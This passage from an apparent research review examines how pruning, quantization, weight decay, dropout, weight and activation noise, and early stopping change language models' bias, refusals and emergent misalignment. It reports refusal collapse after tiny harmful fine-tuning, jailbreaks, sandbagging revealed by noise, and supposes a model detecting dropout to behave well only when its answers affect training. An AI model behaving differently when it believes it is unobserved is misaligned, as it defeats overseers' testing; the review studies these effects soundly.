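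Aggressive quantization causes the same kind of erosion as heavy pruning. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked Mistral, Phi and a Qwen model the same bias questions at several levels of precision. At 3 bits, the average share of "unknown" answers fell from 76% to 63%, and stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. But among answers that named a person, the stereotyped share fell from about 74% to 66%.

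This study also tracked individual questions, which partly addresses the weakness in the pruning calculation. At 3 bits, 6% to 21% of the questions that had never drawn a stereotyped answer began to draw one. On questions that had drawn one almost every time, the rate of stereotyped answers fell from 96% to 71%. Regression to the mean probably explains little of this movement from both extremes toward the middle, because at 8 bits fewer than 1% of the never-stereotyped questions changed.

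Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) found a similar combination in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*. At 3 bits, LLaMA-3.1-8B's preference for stereotyped over anti-stereotyped sentences fell from 73% to 67%, while its bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 3.8 to 13.0. The model gave lower probabilities to both kinds of sentence, so the researchers conclude that it had become more uncertain, not less biased. The BBQ score could have risen because the model answered "unknown" less often, which increases the standard score for ambiguous questions even if the model's lean stays the same.

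### How the outcome depends on strength

How much Wanda pruning a disposition can withstand varies greatly between models. The table shows Rath and Maliakkal's results for questions that never drew a stereotyped answer from the unpruned model, and gives how many of them drew one at each sparsity.

| Model | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 58.8% |
| Phi | 1.1% | 6.0% | 7.9% | 47.8% |
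| Mistral | 0.8% | 6.7% | 41.1% | 55.0% |

Gemma barely changed until between 50% and 70% pruning, whereas most of the change in Mistral came between 30% and 50%. Before pruning, Mistral also had the weakest habit of abstaining. With only three models, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that pruning removes weaker habits first.

If so, erosion could look like amplification at intermediate strengths. Fitting the before-and-after logit equation to the three models' rates of stereotyped answers gives b ≈ 1.6 at 50% sparsity, which would normally indicate amplification, and b ≈ 0.2 at 70%, which indicates strong erosion. At 50%, the least robust model had lost much of its tendency to abstain while the others had kept theirs, so the three rates diverged. At 70%, all three models had lost that tendency, and their rates converged again. The high value at 50% depends entirely on Mistral,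 since Gemma and Phi alone give b ≈ 0.96.

The same sequence doesn't explain why LLaMA-2 Chat became safer under light pruning, because erosion alone wouldn't add refusals. That gain may be a real regularizing effect, but it appeared clearly in only one model and had reversed by 30% attention sparsity, which removes only about a tenth of all the weights. The experiments with heavier pruning can't confirm or refute it because they started well beyond that range or measured something other than refusals. For now, developers can't predict which sparsity will make a new model safer, and a setting that left one model unchanged may be too strong for another.

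## Setting weight decay

Unlike pruning, weight decay acts while the training data can still counteract its effects. In small controlled experiments, it makes networks behave more uniformly, but the resulting behaviour depends on the architecture and the data. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether changing weight decay makes a safety-trained language model more or less aligned.

### What the coefficient does in AdamW

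AdamW changes each weight twice at every step. As Han and colleagues give it, the update is

w′ = w − η · m/(√v + ε)

w_new = w′ − η · λ · w

where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. For each weight, m is a running average of recent gradients and v a running average of their squares, while ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first line moves the weight to fit the data, and the second shrinks it.

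The ratio m/√v is close to 1 in size when recent gradients agree with one another and close to 0 when they cancel out. The gradient update and weight decay balance when the weight's size equals the size of that ratio divided by λ. With λ = 0.1, gradients that always agree could hold a weight at 10, while a ratio of 0.01 could hold it only at 0.1. Weight decay under AdamW therefore favours weights that the data keep pushing in the same direction.

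The usual coefficient for pretraining is 0.1. That number means little without the learning rate and the length of the run, because each step removes only the fraction ηλ. If the data never push on a weight, the fraction left at the end of training is about

exp(−λ × sum of the learning rates over all steps)

Han and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on 30 billion tokens. By this formula, a coefficient of 0.1 would have removed about 27% of such a weight, and a coefficient of 1.0 about 95%. They also trained the same model on 210 billion tokens, where a coefficient of 0.1 would have removed more than 95%. This may partly explain why the best coefficient for predicting held-out text fell as training got longer. The best values they tried were between 0.5 and 1.0 in the shorter runs, but in the longer run 0.1 did better than 0.3 or 1.0.

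### Two rules that fit the same data

The most direct evidence on whether weight decay favours a fixed kind of behaviour comes from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The counting rule labels a string true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to come after the opening bracket it pairs with.

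Every true string in the training data, such as (()), had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was correctly nested, and every false string broke both rules. The test strings, such as ))((, had equal numbers but were badly nested, so a model would call them true if it was counting brackets and false if it was checking the nesting.

The models had one, two or three layers and were trained with a weight decay coefficient of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. At each depth, 30 models were trained without weight decay and 60 with it, using different random starting weights and data orders. All reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those they had trained on.

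| Layers | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 30 used a shortcut based on the first bracket; the rest counted | All 60 counted |
| 2 | Tended toward nesting, with a wide spread | Followed nesting more reliably, in every model at 0.01 |
| 3 | Varied widely | Moved toward counting |

The difference between models with and without decay was statistically significant at every depth. Weight decay generally made the models more alike, but it favoured counting at one and three layers and nesting at two. A fixed preference for either rule can't explain this. A preference for simple rules can explain it only if the simpler rule changes with depth, which is how Li and colleagues interpret the result.

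The two-layer results are consistent with weight decay strengthening a model's existing disposition, since those models already leaned toward nesting. Most of the one-layer models used the shortcut without weight decay and none did with it, which is closer to a reversal than to amplification.

The shortcut was to call a string true if it began with an opening bracket. No model used it on familiar strings, where it would have mislabelled half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suggest that it was left over from early in training, and that the models had learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. If so, weight decay would have removed it because the training data no longer supported it, much as the shrinkage formulas predict for weakly supported components. So weight decay strengthens what the setup favours only if "favours" means what the architecture and data best support,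 even if most models trained without decay do something else.

Weight decay didn't remove everything that worked against the final rule, though. In the deeper models, one type of attention head became more common with decay. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention patterns of models with these heads, the models followed the nesting rule more closely, so the heads had been interfering with it.

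These rules are poor stand-ins for values for several reasons. The largest transformer had only about 153,000 weights, and each model learned a single task whose two possible rules the researchers knew in advance. A language model's honesty or willingness to cause harm comes from several stages of training on conflicting examples, and it can vary from prompt to prompt. Weight decay also acted on the bracket models from the start of training, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a chat model applies it to dispositions that already exist. Li and colleagues studied 79 larger models that turned English statements into questions, but trained all of them without weight decay.

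The result is still evidence against the claim that weight decay generally pushes models toward either good or bad behaviour, since adding one layer changed the direction of its effect. To predict that effect on a real model, a developer would need to know which behaviour the architecture and data best support, and there is no established way to measure this for values.

### What happens to rare and minority examples

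If weight decay weakens whatever the data support least, behaviours learned from rare examples should weaken most. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, found this pattern for rare tokens. They trained four language models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, at several levels of weight decay.

They measured the loss in two ways. The ordinary average counts every occurrence of a token equally, so common tokens dominate it. The token-balanced loss averages first over each token's occurrences and then over the different tokens, so a token that appears twice counts as much as one that appears 20,000 times. Suppose a common token appears 99 times with a loss of 0.05 and a rare one appears once with a loss of 2. The ordinary average is about 0.07, which looks excellent, while the token-balanced loss is about 1.03.

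| Decay coefficient | Average loss | Token-balanced loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

Raising the weight decay coefficient from 0 to 1.0 increased the average loss by 0.017 and the token-balanced loss by 0.097. Loss barely changed on the most common tokens and rose mostly on tokens that appeared only a few times in the data, so the average loss reflected little of the damage.

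These figures somewhat overstate the practical harm. The models' accuracy per token fell only from 98.80% to 98.71%, so they still usually chose the right token, but with less confidence. Pinto and colleagues also measured loss on the training text itself, which the smaller models had read about 25 times. Some of the increase may therefore come from memorising less, which needn't make a model worse on new text. At the usual coefficient of 0.1, both losses were close to their values without decay.

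Strong weight decay could similarly weaken a refusal or a harmful habit that a chat model learned from a handful of examples, and the average loss might not show this change in alignment.

A minority of examples can also contradict the rest of the data instead of just being rare. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In one set of runs, they trained on half of all possible sums and randomized the answers to 35% of those.

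Without weight decay, the network learned the correct rule but also memorised thousands of wrong answers, so it scored close to 100% on both the training sums and new ones. With enough weight decay, it still scored 100% on new sums, but its score on the training data fell to about 65% because it now gave the true answers to the corrupted sums instead of the ones it had been trained to give.

Doshi and colleagues traced this to individual units in the network. Some units had weights that followed a repeating wave, which the network uses to compute the correct rule, while others had irregular weights. Deleting the irregular units one by one lowered accuracy on the corrupted sums but left it high on the uncorrupted ones, so the irregular units were storing the memorised answers. In networks trained with enough weight decay, almost all units followed the wave pattern.

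The model learned the majority pattern because those examples shared a rule. A single set of weights could fit all the correct sums, whereas each random answer had to be memorised separately, which required larger weights than the penalty allowed. The majority doesn't have to be right for this to happen. If most of a fine-tuning dataset showed a model complying with harmful requests, and a few scattered refusals had nothing in common, the same penalty would remove the refusals.

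Bad examples that follow a pattern would be harder for good examples to override. If a dataset always rewards compliance when a request begins with a role-play, the model can learn that exception with a few shared weights instead of memorising each case. Exceptions in partially aligned models often follow such patterns, but the experiment used only random errors, so it doesn't show that weight decay would remove patterned ones.

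Weight decay isn't always needed for the majority to win, either. Doshi and colleagues found that networks with plenty of training data corrected some of the wrong answers without any explicit regularizer. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) likewise trained a network on modular addition without weight decay and got perfect accuracy on new sums. The paper treats weight decay as secondary, helping to stabilise and simplify what the network learns.

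Too much weight decay also destroyed the correct rule. The networks first learned to add, then lost the ability as their weights shrank to almost nothing. Doshi and colleagues saw this collapse only with adaptive optimizers and certain kinds of unit, so it may not occur in the same form in language models.

### Why bias can rise at both ends of the range

In the image classifiers studied in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, the effect of weight decay on bias did not change steadily with the strength of the decay. The researchers took CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and labelled half of the classes positive and the other half negative. They then inverted the colours of more negative images than positive ones, so that inversion became a misleading clue to the label.

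Suppose 30% of the inverted images were positive. A classifier that classified 30% of them as positive would match the bias in the data, while one that classified only 20% as positive would amplify it. The researchers measured this amplification at weight decay coefficients from 0.00001 to 0.01, repeating the experiment with 20 different assignments of classes to labels.

Bias amplification was lowest at a weight decay coefficient of 0.00052 and rose on either side. The researchers suggest a different cause for each rise. With strong weight decay, a network can learn only the easiest features, and inverted colours are very easy to recognise. With weak decay, it can learn both what is in the picture and whether the colours are inverted, and it uses the colour cue to make its predictions more confident.

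The explanation for strong decay matters for alignment because it would apply to any shortcut that is easier to learn than the intended behaviour. For example, a chat model might learn to refuse requests that contain alarming words instead of judging whether the requests are harmful. Strong weight decay could then increase its reliance on those words. But the researchers note that their explanation assumes the misleading clue is easy to recognise. They had made it so in their experiment, and a different clue might not produce the same curve.

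The most accurate classifiers used a coefficient of 0.00019, well below the value that minimised bias amplification, so tuning weight decay for accuracy alone would have left some avoidable bias. Even 0.0001, the researchers' standard setting, would have removed well over half of a weight that received no gradient from the data, because the learning rate started at 0.1 and training ran for 500 epochs. Language models use a much larger coefficient, 0.1, but copying a coefficient from one type of training to another requires accounting for the learning rate and the length of training.

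A V-shaped curve also limits what an experiment with two settings can show. Comparing 0.0001 with 0.0005 would suggest that increasing weight decay reduces bias amplification, while comparing 0.0005 with 0.01 would suggest the opposite. Both conclusions would be correct for the range tested.

### How pretraining decay affects later fine-tuning

The experiments so far measured behaviour at the end of a single training run. Han and colleagues studied a model's ability to learn from further training, which they call its plasticity. They pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks and measured how well they performed.

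Models pretrained with more weight decay than usual learned better from fine-tuning. On reasoning tasks, the best coefficient was 1.0 for all four groups of models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.3 for the one group trained on 140. Higher decay could help even when it made the base model worse at predicting text. At 140 tokens per parameter, pretraining loss rose from 2.609 with a coefficient of 0.1 to 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, yet both models with higher decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

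The effect is unlikely to depend on one particular choice of fine-tuning settings. Han and colleagues fine-tuned 216 more copies of the OLMo-2 models on two mathematics datasets, varying the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Models pretrained with more weight decay consistently performed better across these combinations. Weight decay was the only difference between the pretraining runs compared, so it must have caused the improvement.

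Han and colleagues are less sure why. Higher decay reduced the gap between the models' losses on training text and on held-out text, so the models fit the exact training text less closely. It also made it easier for a simple classifier to detect information such as the sentiment of a film review from the model's internal activity. Either change could make new training more effective, but the researchers describe these explanations as correlational.

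One of the twelve tasks was safety training. They fine-tuned each base model on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 safety examples. An automatic judge then rated how harmful each model's answers to 100 harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 4. They report that higher pretraining weight decay helped on this task too.

This is not evidence that weight decay makes models safer. Han and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on harmful data. If higher decay makes a model learn more from whatever it is trained on next, it could help a developer teach refusals and also help someone else remove them. They also did not test whether a model that had already learned to refuse would keep doing so through later training, because all their models started the safety task without any safety training.

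They also measured the models' accuracy on general knowledge and language tests before and after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. The models that learned the new tasks best sometimes lost more accuracy on these tests. If refusals are lost in the same way, a more plastic model might lose them more easily, although general knowledge may be a poor guide to refusals.

The result fits none of the four outcomes defined earlier very well. Pretraining decay seems to have changed how strongly the models responded to later training, while the fine-tuning data determined the direction of the change. This matters more for a developer who releases a model's weights than for one who controls all further training, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them on harmful data.

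### The missing experiment on misalignment

Apart from that safety task, no published study appears to have varied weight decay and measured the effect on a language model's alignment. Researchers who study fine-tuning and safety usually fix it at one value. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment, used 0.01 for every adapter. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), which compared ways to preserve refusals during fine-tuning, used 0.1. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) used 0.01 when updating all the weights and 0 in some other runs. The five defences that Kaczér and colleagues compared did not include weight decay.

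Comparing results across these studies wouldn't help, because they used different models, data and safety tests. The weight decay was also sometimes too weak to matter. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, each run made one pass through 4,100 examples with a peak learning rate of 0.0001. Even with one optimizer step per example, weight decay would have shrunk an adapter weight that received no gradient from the data by less than half a percent.

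That study also repaired its misaligned models by merging each misaligned adapter into the base model and training a new adapter on good examples. As in the earlier merging example, weight decay then pulled the weights toward the misaligned model, but at that strength the pull was negligible.

A useful experiment would need much stronger decay than usual. In Kaczér and colleagues' runs, removing even 10% of an unsupported adapter weight would have taken a coefficient of at least 3, which is 300 times what they used. An experimenter who compared coefficients of 0 and 0.1 would almost certainly find no effect and might wrongly conclude that weight decay preserves alignment.

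Stronger decay on an adapter could even make emergent misalignment worse if, as mentioned earlier, general misalignment takes a smaller weight change than narrow misalignment. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* compared two ways a model can learn to give bad medical advice. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 bad answers produced a general solution, in which the model also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of unrelated questions. To get a narrow solution, the researchers also penalised changes to the model's answers in other fields. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the unrelated questions.

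The general solution fitted the bad medical advice better and used smaller adapter weights. This held for a rank-1 adapter, a rank-32 adapter and a single vector added to the model's internal activity. A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, also describes the general solution as more stable and more efficient.

The researchers didn't test whether weight decay adds to this advantage, and the effect might be small, since training already led to the general solution without strong decay. Very strong decay should eventually have the opposite effect, by returning the model to the original chat model's behaviour.

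A related experiment limited the adapter's rank instead of the size of its weights. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) proposed that a constrained adapter has too little capacity to learn a new skill in detail, so it amplifies an existing misaligned persona that would write insecure code. If so, misalignment should be greatest at intermediate ranks, because a very small adapter could change little and a very large one could learn to write insecure code without changing the model's personality.

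Cundy trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds each. Average misalignment peaked around rank 50, as predicted. Weight decay also tends to reduce the number of components in an adapter, so moderate decay on a large adapter might have a similar effect.

This is weak support for amplification. Only about 2% of the answers were misaligned, and most of the pattern came from two questions. Misalignment also remained significant at the highest ranks, where the constraint should hardly have mattered. Models with higher ranks also learned the coding task better, so they more often answered ordinary questions with code, and the coherence filter tended to discard those answers. Cundy acknowledges these problems and calls the results noisy.

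An experiment on weight decay would also need to separate its effect on alignment from its effect on how much the model learns. Zhang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment usually increased as the loss on the harmful training data fell. When they trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, no schedule gave a clearly better alignment score at an equal or lower training loss. Strong weight decay would probably raise the training loss, so the model could look safer only because it had learned less of the bad advice. Comparing runs at the same training loss, rather than after the same number of steps, would show whether weight decay had any further effect on alignment.

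## Adding dropout or random noise

Researchers have tested dropout more directly than weight decay, by raising it in pretrained language models and measuring an unwanted tendency before and after. Most of the measures fell or stayed the same. Adding weak random noise to a finished model's weights tends not to affect its refusals, but strong noise tends to eliminate them.

### Dropout and gendered associations

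Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, studied BERT and ALBERT, two early Google language models that fill in missing words instead of holding conversations. They wanted to know whether the models linked professions to one gender, and they measured this in four ways:

- **Pronouns.** The model decides whom a pronoun refers to. The score is the correlation between how readily it links "she" to a profession and the share of women in that profession. Zero means no gendered link.
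- **Similarity.** The model rates how similar a sentence about a nurse is to the same sentence about a man and about a woman. The score is again a correlation with employment statistics.
- **Biographies.** The model guesses people's professions from real biographies. The score shows how steeply the accuracy gap between men and women rises with a profession's gender imbalance.
- **Completions.** The model fills a blank in a sentence about a named person. The score is the average number of words per sentence template that it supplies significantly more often for one gender.

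BERT Large already used a dropout rate of 0.10. Webster and colleagues raised it to 0.15 for attention and 0.20 for other hidden units, then trained the model for another 100,000 steps, a tenth of its original training. ALBERT Large had no dropout, so they added it at a rate of 0.05.

| Measure | BERT before | BERT after | ALBERT before | ALBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, gender correlation | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
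| Similarity, gender correlation | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Biographies, slope | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Completions after names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Pronouns, task score | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Similarity, task score | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The pronoun correlation fell by 0.27 in BERT and 0.29 in ALBERT, and the similarity correlation fell by 0.13 in both. The models started at different levels but dropped by nearly the same amount, as we would expect if the regularizer shifted both in the same direction. This experiment is the strongest evidence so far that a generic regularizer can move models in one desirable direction.

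It could still be erosion, because both models started on the stereotyped side of zero. A model with reversed associations would settle the question, since a shift would push its correlation further below zero and erosion would bring it back up toward zero. Webster and colleagues accidentally produced such models when they trained on text with the gendered words swapped, because one version of this training overcorrected and gave negative correlations. But they tested higher dropout only on the original models.

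The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers tried several dropout rates and reported the one with the lowest correlations, which favours lucky results. They also compared the resulting model with the public one rather than with a copy given the same extra training at the old dropout rate. In BERT, some of the fall in correlations may reflect general damage, because a model that answers more randomly shows weaker correlations of every kind. BERT's similarity score also fell and became unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across five runs. ALBERT's task scores fell by only 0.01, so damage is a less likely explanation there.

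However, ALBERT's gendered completions rose while BERT's fell sharply from almost the same level, so the starting disposition can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. Completions come from the pretrained model, whereas the other three measures come from models trained further on a task. Dropout may have made ALBERT rely less on gender in those tasks without removing the association itself.

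Fine-tuning on the similarity task brought back some of the gendered correlations that dropout had reduced in BERT, but they stayed lower than in the public model. Dropout had probably removed useful information too, since the model's accuracy fell when Webster and colleagues froze most of its layers and trained only the last few on the task.

### Retraining results that point both ways

Viswanath and Zhang (*FairPy*, 2023) retrained GPT-2 and BERT with changed dropout settings and got less consistent results. The table shows three of their gender bias measures. The association score compares the model's internal representations of words. The other two are percentages based on how often the model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an alternative.

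| Measure | Neutral value | GPT-2 before | GPT-2 after | BERT before | BERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association score | 0 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 0.68 |
| StereoSet | 50 | 47.9 | 58.4 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| Sentence likelihood | 50 | 56.9 | 63.8 | 57.3 | 54.6 |

On StereoSet, both BERT and GPT-2 moved toward stereotypes. BERT already leaned that way, but GPT-2 started slightly on the other side of neutral, so the two results together look more like a shared shift toward stereotypes than amplification of each model's existing lean. The association score fell in both models, so a model's internal associations can evidently weaken while its preference for stereotyped sentences grows.

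Dropout may not have caused any of these changes. Viswanath and Zhang retrained both models on Yelp reviews in which they had swapped the gendered words, which is itself a treatment for gender bias, and they don't report results for models retrained on the same reviews without the dropout change. The mixed results are a reason to use more than one measure of bias, but they are only weak evidence against the earlier experiment.

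### How far developers still use dropout

Webster and colleagues advised developers to keep dropout. Most of the field has since moved away from it, for reasons unrelated to bias. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) pretrained BERT and two Pythia models at dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and found that the models without dropout performed best on every measure. Dropout mainly keeps a model from memorising examples it sees repeatedly, but large models see most of their pretraining data only once.

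Dropout is still used, though. Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024), in *STLM Engineering Report*, found that it helps models with fewer than 100 million parameters when they overfit small datasets. Fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset, so dropout is more likely to be useful there than in pretraining. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, cite a 2026 Microsoft model, MAI-Thinking-1, as an example of ordinary dropout at large scale.

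Dropout might also make a disposition, good or bad, harder to change later. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* tested two methods for editing what a trained model has learned. The method that uses gradients to change weights worked better on models trained without dropout, while the method that changes internal representations worked about equally well with and without it. Dropout may have hindered the first method by spreading each piece of learning over more units, leaving no single place to edit.

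### The safety basin

Noise added to a finished model gives training no chance to repair the damage. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested how much of it refusals can withstand. They picked a random direction, scaled it separately for each layer, and moved the model's weights along it:

new weights = original weights + α · random direction

With this scaling, α = 0.1 means the change to each layer is a tenth as large as the layer's own weights, measured by the square root of the sum of squares. Peng and colleagues gave the model 80 harmful requests at each of about 20 values of α and counted the answers that contained no refusal phrase.

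Peng and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Mistral and Vicuna chat models. In all four, refusals stayed near their original level under small changes, then collapsed almost at once as the changes grew. They call the flat region the safety basin. A different set of harmful requests and a different judge, Llama Guard 2, gave the same shape, so the collapse isn't just a result of counting gibberish as harmful.

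A single test of noise can mislead because noise of the same size can remove either a model's refusal or its arithmetic, as LLaMA-2's answers at five points along one direction show. At α = −0.25, the model solved a simple budgeting problem correctly but also began a guide to creating computer viruses. At α = +0.25, it refused to help with viruses but failed the budgeting problem. At ±0.5, it produced gibberish.

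Models with similar refusal rates can also differ in how well their refusals hold up under noise. Before any noise, all four models refused more than 97% of 520 harmful requests. Peng and colleagues then averaged each model's safety over changes of up to half the size of its weights. A score of 100 would mean every altered version refused every request. LLaMA-2 scored 85 and Vicuna 77. The system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) mattered even more than the model. An older version of Mistral scored 74 with its usual system prompt and 21 without it.

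*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested six sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that larger models had wider basins. The smallest, with half a billion weights, had no clear basin. The paper reports basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge as well as for safety. The safety basin was as wide as the general-knowledge basin in the Llama and Qwen models tested but much narrower in Mistral, so noise could make Mistral unsafe while it remained competent.

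Noise can change a model's underlying disposition even inside a flat basin, where test scores stay the same. Chen and colleagues found basins when they scored answers as right or wrong, but smooth curves when they measured the probabilities behind the answers. Suppose noise lowers the probability of refusing a request from 99.8% to 73%. A model that always gives its most likely answer still refuses, so its score doesn't change. If the model samples its answers, as chatbots usually do, it now complies about a quarter of the time. Some of the apparent preservation inside the basin may therefore be erosion that the test can't detect. Chen and colleagues argue that this effect doesn't fully explain basins, because the wording of answers often changed inside the basin while their content stayed correct.

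### Why random noise is gentler than fine-tuning

A model that keeps refusing harmful requests under considerable noise can still stop refusing them after very little fine-tuning. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on ten harmful examples, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from under 1% to 85%.

Random noise and fine-tuning on harmful examples change the weights in different directions. In a model with n weights, a random change typically has only about 1/√n of its length along any particular direction. For 7 billion weights, that is about one part in 84,000, so noise moves the model very little along the few directions that would disable refusals, while fine-tuning on harmful examples moves it straight along them. Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction and found that even a tiny step along it ruined every ability they tested.

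They also proved a limit on how much safety any fine-tuning can remove from a model that tolerates noise:

safety after fine-tuning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Here p is the model's average safety under noise with standard deviation σ, d is the total distance that fine-tuning moves the weights, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee applies to the fine-tuned model with the same noise added. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. If d were 0.003, at least 61% of answers would remain safe. But moving each of the 7 billion weights by one ten-millionth makes d about 0.008, and the guarantee falls to about 7%. The theorem is correct, but it guarantees little safety under realistic fine-tuning.

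Noise during training may be more useful. Chen and colleagues pretrained a small GPT-2 model while adding fresh noise to its weights at every step. This widened its basin, and the model lost less of its earlier ability when they later fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions. They tested whether it kept its abilities but did not test refusals. If dispositions behave the same way, the method would preserve whatever the model had learned, including harmful habits.

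### Noise in activations

Researchers can instead add noise to a model's activations, the signals that pass between its layers. This can affect refusals differently from adding noise to the weights.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If E is noise in the weights and e is noise in the activations, the layer's outputs are

weight noise: Wx + Ex

activation noise: Wx + e

For a single input x, the effect of weight noise, Ex, could be identical to activation noise, e. But the effect of weight noise grows with the size of the input, while activation noise stays the same size, so activation noise can drown out a weak signal. If a refusal depends on a weak signal, activation noise could remove the refusal without much effect on the rest of the answer.

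Developers usually sample weight noise once, which produces one altered model that behaves consistently. They typically sample activation noise afresh for each token, so the model can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. If each attempt had a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer, a user who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. A developer who tests each prompt only once would underestimate that risk.

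Activation noise can raise or lower the number of refusals. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) added it to models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. At a moderate strength, the Ouro Thinking models skipped their usual reasoning and opened with a one-line refusal, so their refusal rate rose. At four times that strength, some of the models stopped refusing, but they produced broken or off-topic text rather than harmful answers. Searching only for refusal phrases would make the models look safer in the first case and less safe in the second, although neither result shows a change in their willingness to cause harm.

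Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that noise can also bring back abilities that a model was trained or told to hide.

### Models can notice the noise

Fornasiere and colleagues found that models can detect noise in their activations, whereas experiments of this kind assume that noise only disturbs a model. They showed two sentences to each of eight models with 8 to 36 billion weights, applied dropout or Gaussian noise to the activations for one sentence, and asked which sentence had been perturbed. At suitable perturbation strengths, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right.

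The noise wasn't simply pushing the models to choose the perturbed sentence, because they answered correctly at the same strengths when Fornasiere and colleagues asked an unrelated question, such as which sentence was about animals. Given only one sentence, most models reported strong noise at least 96% of the time, and no model reported a perturbation in more than 13% of unperturbed sentences. Two Qwen models could partly tell dropout from noise without any examples.

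A model that treats noise as a sign that someone is testing it might refuse more often for that reason, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the noise had improved its disposition. Dropout poses a related problem because developers normally switch it off after training. A model that could detect dropout could guess whether its answers would affect its weights, and could behave well only when they would.

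Fornasiere and colleagues didn't test whether models change their behaviour in this way. At a dropout rate of 0.1, a common setting, only two of the eight models would have started to detect the dropout. But none of the eight had trained with dropout, according to their developers' reports, and a model that had might be more sensitive to it. An experimenter can reduce the problem by finding the strength at which a model starts to report the noise, then testing its behaviour both below and above that level.

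### Whether any of these results show amplification

Strong noise moves safety-trained models from refusing toward complying. The noise could be eroding the model's existing behavior or shifting it toward harm, and distinguishing the two requires prompts on which the model already misbehaves. Peng and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 six published jailbreaks, four of which worked on the original model. Some slightly perturbed versions of the model resisted the jailbreaks much better. This suggests that noise erodes existing behavior, whether the model was refusing or complying.

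The jailbreak evidence is weak, however. Attackers had selected or optimised those prompts to work on one exact set of weights, so almost any change to the weights would probably break some of them. Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker could design prompts that work on several perturbed versions of the model at once.

The increases in ALBERT's gendered completions and BERT's StereoSet score are the closest signs of amplification, but neither is good evidence for it. In each case, the same treatment changed another model in a way that amplification doesn't predict.

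Combining several noisy copies of a model could amplify its existing disposition. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* describes a defence that adds noise to the numerical representation of the prompt and aggregates the results as it generates each token. The defence resisted jailbreaks with less loss of usefulness than the defences it was compared with. A majority vote illustrates how aggregation can reverse the effect of noise. If each of 11 noisy copies independently refuses a request with probability 80%, the majority refuses 98.8% of the time. If each refuses with probability 20%, the majority refuses only 1.2% of the time. This amplification comes from the vote rather than the noise, and it would make a jailbreak that works on most copies succeed almost every time.

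## Choosing when to stop fine-tuning

Early stopping keeps what a model learns first and prevents what it would have learned later, so its effect on alignment depends on the order in which skills and dispositions change. If a model learns its task in the first 100 steps and becomes misaligned over the next 1,000, stopping at step 100 avoids the misalignment and sacrifices almost no task performance. If it learns the task and becomes misaligned at the same time, stopping early enough to avoid the misalignment sacrifices much of that performance. If safety drops at first and later recovers, stopping early can leave the model at its least safe. Experiments have found examples of all three patterns. Developers can't yet use the early-stopping formula to predict which one a real model will follow, so they have to test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

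### Misalignment that appears after the task is learned

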